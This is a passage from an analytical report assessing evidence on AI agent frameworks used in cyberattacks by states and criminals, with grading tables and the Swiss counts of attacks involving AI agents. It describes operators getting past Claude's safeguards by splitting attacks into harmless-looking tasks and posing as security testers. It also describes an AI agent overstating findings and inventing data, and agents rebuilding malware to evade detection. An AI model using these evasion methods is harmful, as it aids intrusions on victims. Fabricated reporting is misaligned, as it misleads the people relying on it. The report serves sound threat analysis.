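"Enabled access to" is defensible in a loose sense. The backup service already had permission to enter its customers' systems, so the stolen credentials may have given the intruders a way into each of them. But 2,250 is not the number of tenants they entered. They did enter some, since Microsoft saw them active in multiple ConnectWise customers' environments, according to Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*.

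Other figures from the same events measure different things. Microsoft counted hundreds of organisations as targets of Storm-0940's wider campaign. It said most of this targeting failed, though the group gained lasting administrator-level access at "many" organisations. *ConnectWise CTO On Cloud Backup Cyberattack* (Haranas, 2026) reports thousands of affected ConnectWise partners, but "affected" may mean only that a partner lost its backup service when ConnectWise suspended it.

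Microsoft's figures on speed need the same care. It reported 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute, and also more than 111,000 failed log-ons on 11 October. At 2,900 a minute, 111,000 attempts would take about 38 minutes, so if both figures describe the same activity, that rate must have been a burst and not the pace of the whole day. Nearly 98% of the activity ended in lockouts, in which the system blocks an account after repeated failures, so most of those attempts had almost no chance of working. In the formula from the previous section, the number of attempts was very large and the success rate very small.

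The attribution to China's government rests on different evidence. Greig reports that Microsoft connected the attack to Storm-0940 because network addresses published by ConnectWise matched addresses in Microsoft's own investigations. Such a match is useful but not conclusive, since several people can use the same address at different times. It also links the attack only to Storm-0940, whose link to the Chinese state depends on Microsoft's earlier work. Microsoft uses the name "Storm" for groups it is still working to identify.

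### Intrusions in under three hours

According to the FBI, some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access (an administrator's powers over a system) in under three hours. This figure matches Microsoft's report. Microsoft was in a good position to observe the timing because it runs many of the services that the intruders entered and can see when each sign-in happened.

"Some" describes only the fastest cases and doesn't specify how many there were. To use invented numbers, if a group targeted 300 organisations, the FBI's sentence would be true whether the group gained privileged access to five of them within three hours or to 200. The median time, or the share of targets compromised within three hours, would be a much better measure of the danger.

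The FBI's notice also gives no time for a comparable intrusion without ARTEX, although it states that the framework "significantly reduces" the time an attack takes. Storm-0940 has been active since 2021, so the natural comparison would be with its own earlier intrusions. A practised group with stolen credentials might have been quick even without an agent. The three-hour figure is therefore poor evidence of how many hours the framework saved, though it is good evidence that a defender sometimes has less than an afternoon to respond.

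The FBI also claims that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated campaigns, and Cisco Talos likewise thinks such frameworks lower the skill an attacker needs. This is plausible because the operator has little to do. But Storm-0940 had five years of practice, so its case doesn't show what a beginner could achieve, and the skill of the South Korean intruder remains unclear.

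### Why exposed consoles are not attacks

The FBI's figure of more than 1,600 exposed consoles came from Censys, as Greig notes. The original Censys post, Lake's *ARTEX* (2026), was published on 5 November and gives 1,465 hosts. A host is a single computer, which can run more than one copy of a program, so the two figures may use different units. Censys also revised the post four days later and may have updated its count. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that the much larger figure from late November, 8,427, is a count of IP addresses. A rented server can change its address, so that total may include the same installation several times.

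Whatever unit it counts, a scan does not show whether the operator has ever started a job, which systems the job targeted, or whether the owners of those systems had agreed to a test. Сизов reports that Silas Cutler of Censys said authorised testers run many of the installations.

More than 800 of the installations Censys found did not require a password. A stranger who came across one could use it to start an attack, so tracing an attack to a console does not necessarily identify the attacker. Testers who carelessly leave their installations open also make misuse easier. ARTEX does not need to be reachable from the internet, and Сизов notes that it is unclear why hundreds of copies were.

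The number of attacks per console could be anything from zero to dozens. The South Korean case involved one known installation and several breached firms, while a thousand consoles on students' servers might do no damage. *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Poireault, 2026) treats exposed consoles as activity in its headline, but its summary says only that use "could be spreading" beyond the known campaigns.

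The same caution applies to other frameworks. Cisco Talos reported more than 700 reachable installations of PentAGI, one of the five offensive frameworks that CISA named. That figure also came from a Censys search, so it has the same weakness. A sudden rise in such counts is still worth investigating, because it suggests that more people are at least trying a framework.

### The interests of those who report

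Security companies do most of the investigating, and they sell protection against what they find. A week after its console count, Censys, whose business is internet scanning, argued in a second post, *ARTEX and AI Attack Tools* (Lake, 2026), that first-party internet scanning is essential. Google's report includes a link for hiring Mandiant. Microsoft has a further interest because it owns the service the intruders were trying to enter and benefits from an account that places the weak point in another company's product.

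None of this makes the findings false. A company caught inventing an attack would lose customers, and rivals often examine the same intrusions. The bias is more likely to affect what a company chooses to report and emphasize. The fastest break-in goes into the summary, the failures go further down, and intrusions on networks where the company has no customers may not appear at all.

Agencies have a reason to warn early. The FBI would draw more complaints for staying silent before a serious attack than for issuing a warning after which little happened. It also wants busy organisations to act, and a warning that says "enabled access to" is more likely to get them to do so than one that says "attempted sign-ins". Agencies also depend on companies for much of their data, so they can repeat a company's error under the government's name.

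Victims know the most about the damage, but they also have the strongest reasons to play it down. In the interview with Haranas, ConnectWise's chief technology officer stressed how quickly the company was helping its partners and said it had seen no suspicious activity for more than 24 hours, while the service was still suspended. Victims may also overstate the attacker's skill, because a breach by a foreign government's AI agents is less embarrassing than one caused by a badly protected password. Investigators still need the information victims provide. Microsoft could not have made its link to Storm-0940 in the way it did without the network addresses that ConnectWise published.

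### A scale for grading later reports

The scale below is for individual claims. A single report often contains claims of very different quality.

| Grade | What supports the claim | Example from the ARTEX record |
|---|---|---|
| A | An investigator examined the victim's systems or the intruder's own records, and described what they contained | An intruder used ARTEX in the South Korean campaign |
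| B | Someone with direct access reports a result, but without a full count or a comparison | Storm-0940 gained privileged access in under three hours at some organisations |
| C | Someone infers the claim from an indirect measure, or good sources conflict | Exposed consoles show that attacks are widespread; the South Korean intruder wanted money |
| D | A publication repeats or strengthens a claim without new evidence, or the only link is timing | Intruders hacked 2,250 tenants; ARTEX caused the outages of November 2026 |

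The November outages get the lowest grade because no published evidence tied them to ARTEX. They happened while the framework was in the news, but services also fail for ordinary reasons.

A separate observation can raise a claim's grade, but repetition does not, even by an official source. The claim that more than one group has misused ARTEX deserves an A because it rests on separate observations. CrowdStrike read an intruder's files, Microsoft saw sign-ins to its own services, and Amazon published a study of further campaigns on the day of the FBI's first notice. In late October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described attacks on multiple high-value targets. The number of groups is harder to establish because security companies choose their own names for the groups they follow, so VAPOR PANDA and Storm-0940 could be two groups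 or one group with two names.

A first-hand claim can also be too vague to use in a calculation. CISA said in its December bulletin that it had responded to numerous incidents involving offensive frameworks. That claim gets a B. It is first-hand, which the FBI could not show for most of its first notice, but "numerous" could mean a dozen or several hundred. To raise the grade to an A, CISA would need to publish how many incidents there were, how many of the intrusions succeeded, and how its responders knew that a framework was involved.

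## What states gain from open frameworks

A government with trained hackers can write its own agent framework, so it isn't obvious why it would want a free one. Microsoft's work on ARTEX indicates that a China-linked group used one, but not why. A free framework might let a state attack faster and in more places at once, or do the same work with fewer people. Its attacks might also be harder to trace because thousands of others use the same tool. A government without a hacking programme might get one at little cost.

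The evidence for these gains varies a lot, so each finding below has one of three labels. "Observed in use" means investigators saw someone do it in real work. "Shown in tests" means someone demonstrated it in a laboratory, simulation or trial. "Projected" means it is an inference about what could happen or why.

### The September 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its commercial programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November, attributed the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

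The operators picked the targets. Their framework split each job into small technical tasks, so that each looked harmless by itself, and passed them to several Claude agents. The operators also claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing defences. The agents surveyed networks, found weaknesses, tried out stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data. People stepped in to approve the move from surveying to attacking, the use of stolen credentials and the choice of what to take.

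Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and people did the rest. It inferred this from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, without defining a unit of work. Two examples in the report suggest an even smaller human share. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. Measured by time, people did only about 3 to 5% of the work in these examples, excluding the labour of building the framework.

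Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check everything, which slowed them down. False findings were a problem in the ARTEMIS study as well.

Very little of this depended on an open agent framework. Claude Code was a commercial product running a closed model, and the operators had written the surrounding attack framework themselves. Most of the tools they attached to it, such as network scanners and password crackers, were open-source. The campaign could probably have gone ahead unchanged if no public agent frameworks had been available that summer. Anthropic interrupted it by closing the accounts as it found them, over ten days.

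Security researchers outside the company fairly criticised the report for omitting technical indicators, such as network addresses, that would have let others check it. Anthropic's later report of September 2026 does list indicators for many of its cases. Anthropic also described the attack as "largely executed without human intervention", which is hard to reconcile with people approving every important step. It published no evidence for the link to the Chinese state, and by September 2026 it attributed the campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored group. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since the earlier report ends by recommending AI for defence.

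On the previous section's grading scale, the claim that intruders used Claude Code in real break-ins gets an A, because Anthropic could examine the sessions. The 80 to 90% figure gets a B, and the link to the Chinese state gets a C. The evidence of the automation in use comes from only one campaign and one company's records.

### State-linked groups in Google's reports

Google sees a different set of users, and its 2026 reports show their use of AI changing gradually. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described government-backed groups from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia using language models for technical research, choosing targets and writing phishing messages. By May, Google had noticed that Chinese and North Korean groups were particularly interested in using AI to find software flaws. The next edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 8 September, was subtitled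 "From Prompting to Autonomy".

The September findings on particular groups are less dramatic than that subtitle. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* lists several. Basin Castle, a China-linked group, asked models to profile valuable targets, translate deceptive messages and help with failed commands. The Iran-backed Calanque Ion looked up email addresses and translated text. Ravine Castle, also linked to China, used Google's Gemini model throughout its operations, from gathering intelligence to writing propaganda. A North Korean group, Midnight Neptune, used AI to support cryptocurrency theft.

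All of this was observed in use, but a chatbot can do much of it without any framework. The clearest exception is a Chinese group's experiments with an automated pipeline for breaking into systems and continuing the attack once inside. Google observed the experiments, but any estimate of how such a pipeline would perform against a defended target is still a projection.

The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) had a stronger subtitle, "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", and described attackers as increasingly deploying autonomous multi-agent frameworks. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) includes state-linked groups among them. This observed use goes further than the experiments of September. However, the automated attack in Arghire's headline was criminal, so it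 is poor evidence of what governments can do.

### Speed and scale

Speed is the best-supported of the four gains. At its peak, the September 2025 campaign sent several requests per second and worked on many targets in parallel, which no team could do by hand. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian espionage group that used agents to save time in another way. Anthropic's findings are consistent with public reporting linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group.

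The Russian group's agents checked whether security products had started to recognise its malware. When a product did, the agents were observed altering and rebuilding the malware until it went undetected. Defenders normally gain time when they learn to detect a tool, because the attacker has to write a new one. Anthropic argues that automation shifts this burden to defenders, but a lasting advantage for attackers is still a projection, and Anthropic says only that they can outpace defenders "at least in theory".

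The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It also used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. This may matter more to an intelligence service than a faster break-in, because a service that already steals more than its analysts can read gains little from stealing more. In the September 2025 campaign, Anthropic also found that the AI acted most autonomously when collecting and sorting data.

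Speed makes spies easier to notice. Anthropic noticed the 2025 campaign because of its sustained activity. According to a commentary in Lawfare, speed and scale suit attackers who care little about being noticed, and Western governments will mostly keep to slow, careful methods. That prediction is reasonable, but groups linked to other countries also use such methods. In June 2026 Google reported that a China-linked group had spied on North American research institutions for several years, according to SecurityWeek. A campaign like that depends on patience, and thousands of rapid requests could ruin it.

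A capable state also doesn't need an open framework to get this speed. The Russian group built its own automated workflows, as the Chinese group had done in 2025. The two actors Anthropic names as users of public frameworks such as PentAGI were a criminal and a hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause). For a state with good engineers, a free framework mainly saves the time it would take to write one. A China-linked group's use of ARTEX suggests that even practised hackers sometimes find this saving worthwhile.

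### Fewer staff

The same figures also imply a staffing gain. If a person spends ten minutes reviewing every four hours of an agent's work, as in the slower version of Anthropic's first example, one person could in principle supervise 24 jobs at once. In practice the number would be much lower, because jobs don't need attention at convenient intervals and someone has to catch the false findings. The figure of 24 is a projection, although the reduction in routine work was observed in use.

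At least two undergraduates helped run one such operation from the Chinese city of Changsha, according to Anthropic's September 2026 report. One of them was applying for an offensive hacking job at a security company. The group's agents searched security products for unknown flaws, and one workflow found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. Thirteen other agents collected public material on a schedule, including from US military websites. Some of this work continued while the operators were away. The group targeted about 50 organisations and got into several.

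The operators, however, studied computing, and one had already interned at a security company, so they were not beginners. It is also unclear whether they worked for the state. Anthropic describes the operation as espionage and notes that the collected material matched state intelligence priorities, but it does not name a sponsor. The operators did their hands-on hacking only against victims inside China, which would be an odd choice for a foreign intelligence service.

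The skills a state needs may be changing more than the number of people it needs. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. Orchestration means dividing work among agents, giving them the right tools and keeping a long job on course. A published framework contains much of that knowledge. A large service such as China's would therefore probably keep its staff and attack more targets, while a small service could attempt operations it never had enough people for. Both are projections, since no government has published staffing figures from before and after adopting these frameworks.

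### Deniability

Investigators trace an intrusion partly through its tools. A framework that anyone can download gives them almost no clue to the attacker, unlike malware that only one group has. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) reports that many groups have now been observed renting malware or sharing tools, which obscures who is behind an intrusion. The problem predates AI agents, since state hackers have long been able to hide among the many users of Cobalt Strike.

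Agents weaken a second clue, the sophistication of an operation, which investigators used to treat as a sign of a government's money and staff. Anthropic's September 2026 report argues that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal, because one person with an agent can now run a campaign that once required a team. If both clues fail, investigators have to rely more on who the victims were and what the intruder wanted from them.

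An attacker's targets and network addresses are often enough to suggest who is behind an attack. A group that reads the email of Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers is probably not after ransom money, whatever software it uses. In the ARTEX case, Microsoft linked the activity to Storm-0940 through network addresses, despite the framework's popularity.

Running an agent on a closed model can make an operation harder to deny, because the model company may hold a record of the whole operation, including the operators' own descriptions. The people behind three Iranian propaganda operations in Anthropic's report used foreign phone numbers and rerouted their internet traffic to hide their location, but repeatedly named their institutions and job titles in conversation with Claude.

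A state that wants to avoid leaving such a record would run an open framework with an open-weight model on its own machines. One campaign may have done this in part. Deepwatch, a security company summarising research by another firm, Hunt.io, describes operators who used a DeepSeek model to plan attacks and Claude Code to carry them out against government systems and other targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. Deepwatch attributes the campaign "with high confidence to suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators". DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, but it isn't clear whether these operators ran the model themselves. They evidently thought Claude Code was useful enough to accept the risk of exposure.

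A government might choose an open framework to hide its role in an attack, since many other groups use the same tools, though nobody has published evidence that one has done so. Uncertainty about who attacked can also hurt governments. If a criminal uses the same framework as a foreign intelligence service, the victim's government may wrongly blame that service's state and retaliate against it.

### States with weak programmes

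A free framework should add the most marginal risk when a state's alternatives are poor. China has the engineers to build its own framework, but a small country with a handful of security staff doesn't. Weak programmes are therefore the most worrying of the four cases in theory, but there is also the least evidence about them. The state-linked groups described by Google and Anthropic mostly come from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which all had hacking programmes long before agents existed.

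The closest evidence comes from non-state actors. Anthropic reports that one hacktivist got into at least 14 organisations with the help of agents, so a small ministry could presumably do something similar. The ARTEMIS study and the UK institute's tests also suggest this, but neither included a security team trying to stop the intruder, and the targets governments most want to reach usually have one.

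Before open frameworks, weak states could hire contractors or buy from commercial spyware companies, some of which were among the users that Anthropic caught. The gain from a free framework should therefore be measured against what these states could already buy. The framework costs less, and no seller has to approve the customer. But it does not come with trained analysts, knowledge of the target or protection against retaliation, and a state that runs it on a foreign closed model can lose access overnight. The most likely gain is more spying on poorly defended neighbours, dissidents and companies, though this is still a projection.

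### Influence operations

An influence operation tries to shape public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Much of the work is repetitive, such as rewriting news stories, translating them and posting them on a schedule, so it suits an agent. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which operators used stored instructions and custom programs to produce material with little effort. Most of these uses involved a closed model and software the operators had built themselves.

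Anthropic rates each operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for material that stays within a single community on one platform, to six. A French advertising company published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages through some 70 fake news sites, but few real readers responded, and Anthropic placed the operation in category two. Anthropic found signs of paying customers with an interest in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but no evidence that a government directed the work.

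State-linked operations did better when they already had an audience. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write scripts, posts and staff contracts for a local radio station. The station broadcast the material daily, and other local outlets carried it. Anthropic put this operation in category four and linked the operator to an organisation under Russia's foreign intelligence service. The three Iranian operations reached category three through channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

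Distributing content seems to be harder than producing it, and a framework does little to help with distribution. A state that owns broadcasters can use agents to produce content for them more cheaply, while a state without an audience mostly gets more articles that few people read. The reach of these operations was at least partly observed, but their effect on what people believed is only projected.

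An open-weight model without safeguards would remove one obstacle, the refusal of harmful requests. Claude refused to help the operator in the Central African Republic name real people as militants. Being named could have put them in danger from the security forces. The operator switched to anonymous sources, but a model without such safeguards might have fulfilled the original request.

### Military use

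The same report includes six cases of work related to conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four involved designing weapons or their control systems.

| Who | What they used Claude for | How far they got |
|---|---|---|
| A group in northern Yemen | Guidance software for a rocket and two missile programmes | Test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success |
| A researcher linked to the Chinese military | Software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences | Twelve versions of a simulation, later set by default to targets in Taiwan |
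| A person connected to a Chinese defence manufacturer | Specifications and a long proposal for an anti-torpedo system | Documents and parts of the control software |
| Freelance engineers in Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones that could select targets without a person | Simulation, with some code loaded onto real circuit boards |

Anthropic observed the development work directly, but the results had reached only tests, simulations or documents, so any advantage in combat is projected. The actors already had expertise and access to hardware, and Claude mostly did the work of additional programmers. The Yemeni group, for example, used separate Claude agents to write code, do research and review the code. It had also built simulation tools that ran without Claude, so closing its accounts did not undo all its progress.

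An Iran-linked user had Claude help build a program that tracked US naval forces from public information, including ship transponder signals and the names in captions on military photographs. Anthropic observed the user compiling targeting handbooks but reports no attack that used them. In Anthropic's own tests, models have also improved steadily at simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks.

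Published evidence of Chinese military work with open models is limited. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's main research institute, had adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama model. Their tool, ChatBIT, was meant to gather and process intelligence and to support operational decisions. This is evidence that the tool was developed and tested, but not that military units used it.

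The air-defence researcher in Anthropic's report had links to the same academy and connected the jamming software to a second model on an internal network. Anthropic does not identify that model. It may well have been open-weight, since that is the easiest kind to run privately, but a Chinese institute could also have trained its own. The case shows why a military would want a model it can host itself, since Anthropic could ban the researcher's accounts but could not switch off the second model.

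None of these projects depended on an offensive framework such as ARTEX. The military value of openness seems to come mostly from models that work without a foreign supplier and from ordinary open-source components, such as the autopilot that the Yemeni group adapted.

### Democratic governments' own hacking

Democratic governments also break into computers, and at least one has publicly said AI helps. Todd Hemmen, a deputy assistant director of the FBI's Cyber Division, told a conference that AI has "tremendous benefits" for the bureau's remote access operations, its term for hacking. According to 404 Media's *The FBI Is Using AI to Hack Targets*, he said AI can efficiently scan a large network for ways in and then help an operator move through it. He compared these benefits to those hostile states enjoy, and called AI a "game changer".

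This is an official's account of use, but Hemmen gave no cases, so outsiders can't judge how much AI adds. Hemmen also said "autonomous isn't the right word" for these attacks, which suggests people still direct them closely. The FBI has not said whether it uses open frameworks.

Britain has been open about hacking but not about using AI for it. Newsroom America reported in November 2026 that a British general had confirmed offensive cyber operations against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea.

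These statements make a universal ban on offensive frameworks unlikely. A ban that covered governments would take away tools that the FBI considers valuable, and the United States would have little reason to trust that China or Russia had complied, because inspectors can't find every copy of a program the way they can count missiles. A ban with an exception for governments would be easier to agree on and might still restrict criminals. But it would leave foreign intelligence services, the main concern for national security, free to keep using the frameworks.

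Governments could instead try to agree on conduct, for example by putting hospitals or power grids off limits whatever software the attacker uses. This would let them keep their tools, although violations would still be hard to attribute. They could also require a person to approve each attack. That would prevent some accidents, but it would not have prohibited the September 2025 campaign, in which people approved every escalation.

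Domestic law can require more than an international agreement can. 404 Media notes that the FBI has used classified hacking tools in ordinary criminal investigations, which can make it harder for defendants to examine the evidence against them. If an AI agent helped collect that evidence, a defendant would also need to know what instructions it had received and whether anyone had checked its findings. A court could order the FBI to keep and disclose records of both, but it has no such power over a foreign intelligence service.

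## What criminals and other non-state groups gain

In late November 2026, Italy's cybersecurity agency warned that AI agents make even attackers "with little structure" effective on a scale that used to require skilled operators and ample resources. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) quotes the warning, and the FBI and Cisco Talos have made similar claims about ARTEX. If they are right, open frameworks matter more to criminals than to capable states.

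Agent frameworks may help attackers in three ways. They may lower the skill an attack requires, so that people who could not break into a network before now can. They may lower the cost of attacking each target, which makes smaller victims worth attacking. They may also let one attacker work on many targets at once. Lower costs and more simultaneous targets help experts as much as anyone, and mainly raise the number of attempts in the formula for added harm. A lower skill requirement brings in new attackers. This difference matters for policy because an obstacle that stops a beginner may barely delay an expert.

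### Whether beginners can now do expert work

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said in September that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. Using AI "in some capacity" would include a fraudster who uses a chatbot to correct an email, so the statement is poor evidence about threat actors' skill.

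A campaign that Unit 42 described in July 2026 is much more informative, because the researchers could read the agent's logs. The operator, a Chinese speaker in Zhuhai, ran a DeepSeek model in Hermes Agent, a free general-purpose framework. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), a bulletin from a security centre at the University of Texas, describes the parts as off-the-shelf, though the operator had written some of the agent's instructions and search tools. The operator sent one instruction, and the recovered logs contain no further input. The agent looked for software with newly published flaws and tried one product. It judged that product a poor prospect, compared ten product families and switched to a more widely used program.

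Over the whole campaign, the operator tried to exploit more than 460 targets, some through the agent and some by hand. The agent broke into none of them. The operator took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems, all by hand. The true total may be higher, since the operator had deleted a list of further targets before the researchers found the files. The most persistent attack, also by hand, targeted a government body in Malaysia and lasted several days.

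This operator wasn't a beginner either. The person claimed to be a security researcher and maintained a program that collects reports of new flaws and sends out alerts. The case therefore shows that someone with experience can build an autonomous attacker from free parts, but not that the agent could do what its operator could.

Unit 42 argues that the agent failed by a narrow margin, because the systems it tried happened to require a login or lacked a particular setting. Weaker settings would have let the agent in, but they would probably have let in an ordinary script too, so the near miss is weak evidence of added skill. While following an instruction, the agent also exposed the operator's own files to the internet, which is how Unit 42 came to read them. A beginner might not have noticed this mistake.

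A case from Google's September report suggests how skill could pass from experts to beginners. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, a suspected financially motivated attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built a multi-agent framework from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written playbooks. The framework harvested thousands of credentials in under six hours and dealt with faults without an operator. The attacker evidently knew how to get into a cloud system already, but anyone who obtained the playbooks could reuse the knowledge in them. A published offensive framework spreads knowledge in the same way, to many more people.

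The Russian security company Kaspersky has some of the better evidence of a framework doing skilled work. In November it described a campaign against schools, universities and other educational organisations in several African and Latin American countries. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI, one of the frameworks CISA named, after they were inside, The Hacker News reports. It helped them go from surveying a network to controlling all of it. In the university test, ARTEMIS was weak at this stage and the best professionals were strong. But the attackers had got in before using CyberStrikeAI, and people who can do that may be able to do the rest by hand.

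The Italian warning contains the broadest claim. According to Italpress' *L'ACN lancia l'allarme* (2026), the agency's incident-response team described agents that compromise numerous systems within a few hours. Sky TG24's *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI* (2026) reports that traces of AI agents were found in attacks in Italy. This is first-hand information, but "numerous systems", like CISA's "numerous incidents", is hard to use in a calculation. The phrase "little structure" describes how attackers are organised, so it could apply to a highly skilled person working alone.

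However, AI may have made it easy to try an attack without making it easy to succeed. On 21 October, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Hundreds of supposed attack programs for those flaws appeared within days, but most did not work and were probably AI-generated, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026).

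The published cases mostly show people with some skill getting more done. Beginners may well be succeeding too, since investigators seldom learn who carried out an attack, and the hacktivist in Anthropic's report shows how much one person can do. A controlled trial would be more convincing than more anecdotes. Researchers could give beginners and professionals the same framework and test network, and compare both groups with people working without the framework.

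### Cheaper attacks on smaller targets

The evidence on cost is stronger and doesn't depend on anyone's skill. Criminals choose targets partly by what an attack costs. If a criminal expects one attempt in 20 to work and a small victim to pay $10,000, the average attempt brings in $500. Twenty hours of human work per attempt at $60 an hour, the professional rate in the ARTEMIS study, would cost $1,200, for an average loss of $700. An agent that costs $168 per attempt, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy test network, would leave an average profit of $332.

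The payment and the success rate are invented, and the UK institute ran its test with OpenAI's safeguards off, so a criminal could not buy that service as tested. But it is hard to dispute that cheaper attempts make it worthwhile to use agents against organisations that were never worth a skilled person's time. UT Austin RSOC makes this argument about community colleges in Texas. Small colleges, clinics and town halls have relied, often unknowingly, on being too unimportant to attack.

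The bulletin goes too far when it says an attacker's afternoon costs nothing. In the Zhuhai campaign, the agent found more than 25,000 systems in China running the second program, sampled about 100 of them and probed roughly 40. Unit 42 thinks the agent narrowed the search to save on computing. Unit 42 also estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes. That seems far too high for a few dozen version checks and some reading, and a simple script could have done much of the checking just as fast.

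After breaking in, criminals still have to find a buyer for the data or negotiate a ransom, and then move the money without getting caught. The South Korean intruder's records, for example, contained no specific plan for these steps. If these steps remain slow, data theft will grow faster than criminals' income as break-ins become easier.

### More targets at once

Attackers have scanned the whole internet with simple programs for decades. An agent can also decide which results look promising and what to try after a failure. People used to have to make those decisions, which limited how many targets a small group could handle.

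The attack that Google announced on 16 November goes furthest in removing people from this process. Otto describes a system of several agents that watches widely used software for security updates, works out which flaw each update fixes, writes an attack and carries it out. Google believes this was the first cyberattack with no human involvement at any stage of the intrusion, though people still had to build the system and supply it with accounts for the AI models. Victim data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

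Google described the attackers only as Russian-speaking, based on comments in the code, and named no group or state. Comments are weak evidence, since anyone can copy code or write in a second language. One of the scripts deleted tools that rival intruders had left on the victims' servers. This is more typical of criminals competing for the same machines than of spies, but it doesn't settle who the attackers were.

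The case is also poor evidence about published offensive frameworks, because the automated system seems to have been the attackers' own. Google reported the use of two published frameworks, Cairn and PentAGI, in separate activity against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. The attackers' system ran on both leading models and locally hosted ones, so closing its accounts with one company would probably not have stopped it entirely.

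Google's counts of zero-days, flaws that attackers use before the software's maker knows about them, suggest that more advanced attacks are increasing. Google counted 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. However, the August count covers a single month, measures flaws rather than victims, and doesn't separate criminals from states or AI from other causes.

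At least one criminal seems to have used AI to find such a flaw. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day attack program that the company believes was developed with AI. Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks* describes the developer as a criminal who planned to use it against many victims. Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the program. Zero-days used to be so expensive that criminals who had one often used it sparingly. If AI makes them cheap, a criminal could use one against thousands of organisations before a patch exists.

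### What the Swiss counts measure

Switzerland has published a running count of attacks by agents, which is rare, but early figures like these can quickly mislead. The country's National Cyber Security Centre announced its first confirmed cases on 24 November in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*. Attackers had used offensive frameworks against companies and critical infrastructure in at least two sectors. Every attack known to the agency had succeeded.

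Two days later the agency's director, Florian Schütz, gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF the first count, five attacks and four breaches, according to *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026). Three of the attacks targeted critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded. Small and medium-sized companies were also hit and came forward voluntarily. There were no major outages, and nobody knew who the attackers were. The count has changed twice since (Netzwoche, *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an*, 2026; Inside IT, *KI-Agenten attackieren kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur*, 2026).

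| Date | Attacks | Successful | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November | No number given | All | At least two sectors |
| 26 November | 5 | 4 | Three critical infrastructure operators (two breached) and two others (both breached) |
| 2 December | 10 | 3 | Six cantonal authorities (one breached), an IT provider and an educational institution (both breached), two financial companies (neither breached) |
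| 7 December | 12 | At least 4 | As on 2 December, plus a breach in the postal sector by paid testers and one unspecified case |

The number of successful attacks fell from four to three between the second and third counts, although a breach cannot be undone. The most likely explanation is that the December counts leave out the companies that came forward voluntarily. Inside IT describes the 12 reports as attacks on critical infrastructure. If the 2 December count had the same scope, breaches of critical infrastructure rose from two to three, and the figures are consistent. This is an inference, and the agency may have reclassified a case instead.

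On this reading, the share of reported attacks on critical infrastructure that succeeded fell from two in three to three in ten within a week. An organisation is much more likely to notice a break-in than a failed attempt, so the first reports will be mostly successes even if most attacks fail. After the notice, more organisations knew what to look for, so the share fell without agents becoming worse at hacking. Three in ten is probably still too high, because many failures go unnoticed, and ten cases are too few for a reliable rate.

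The postal case should not count as misuse, because it came from a bug-bounty programme, in which an organisation pays outside researchers to find its weaknesses. A tally of "attacks with AI agents" can therefore include lawful work done with the same tools.

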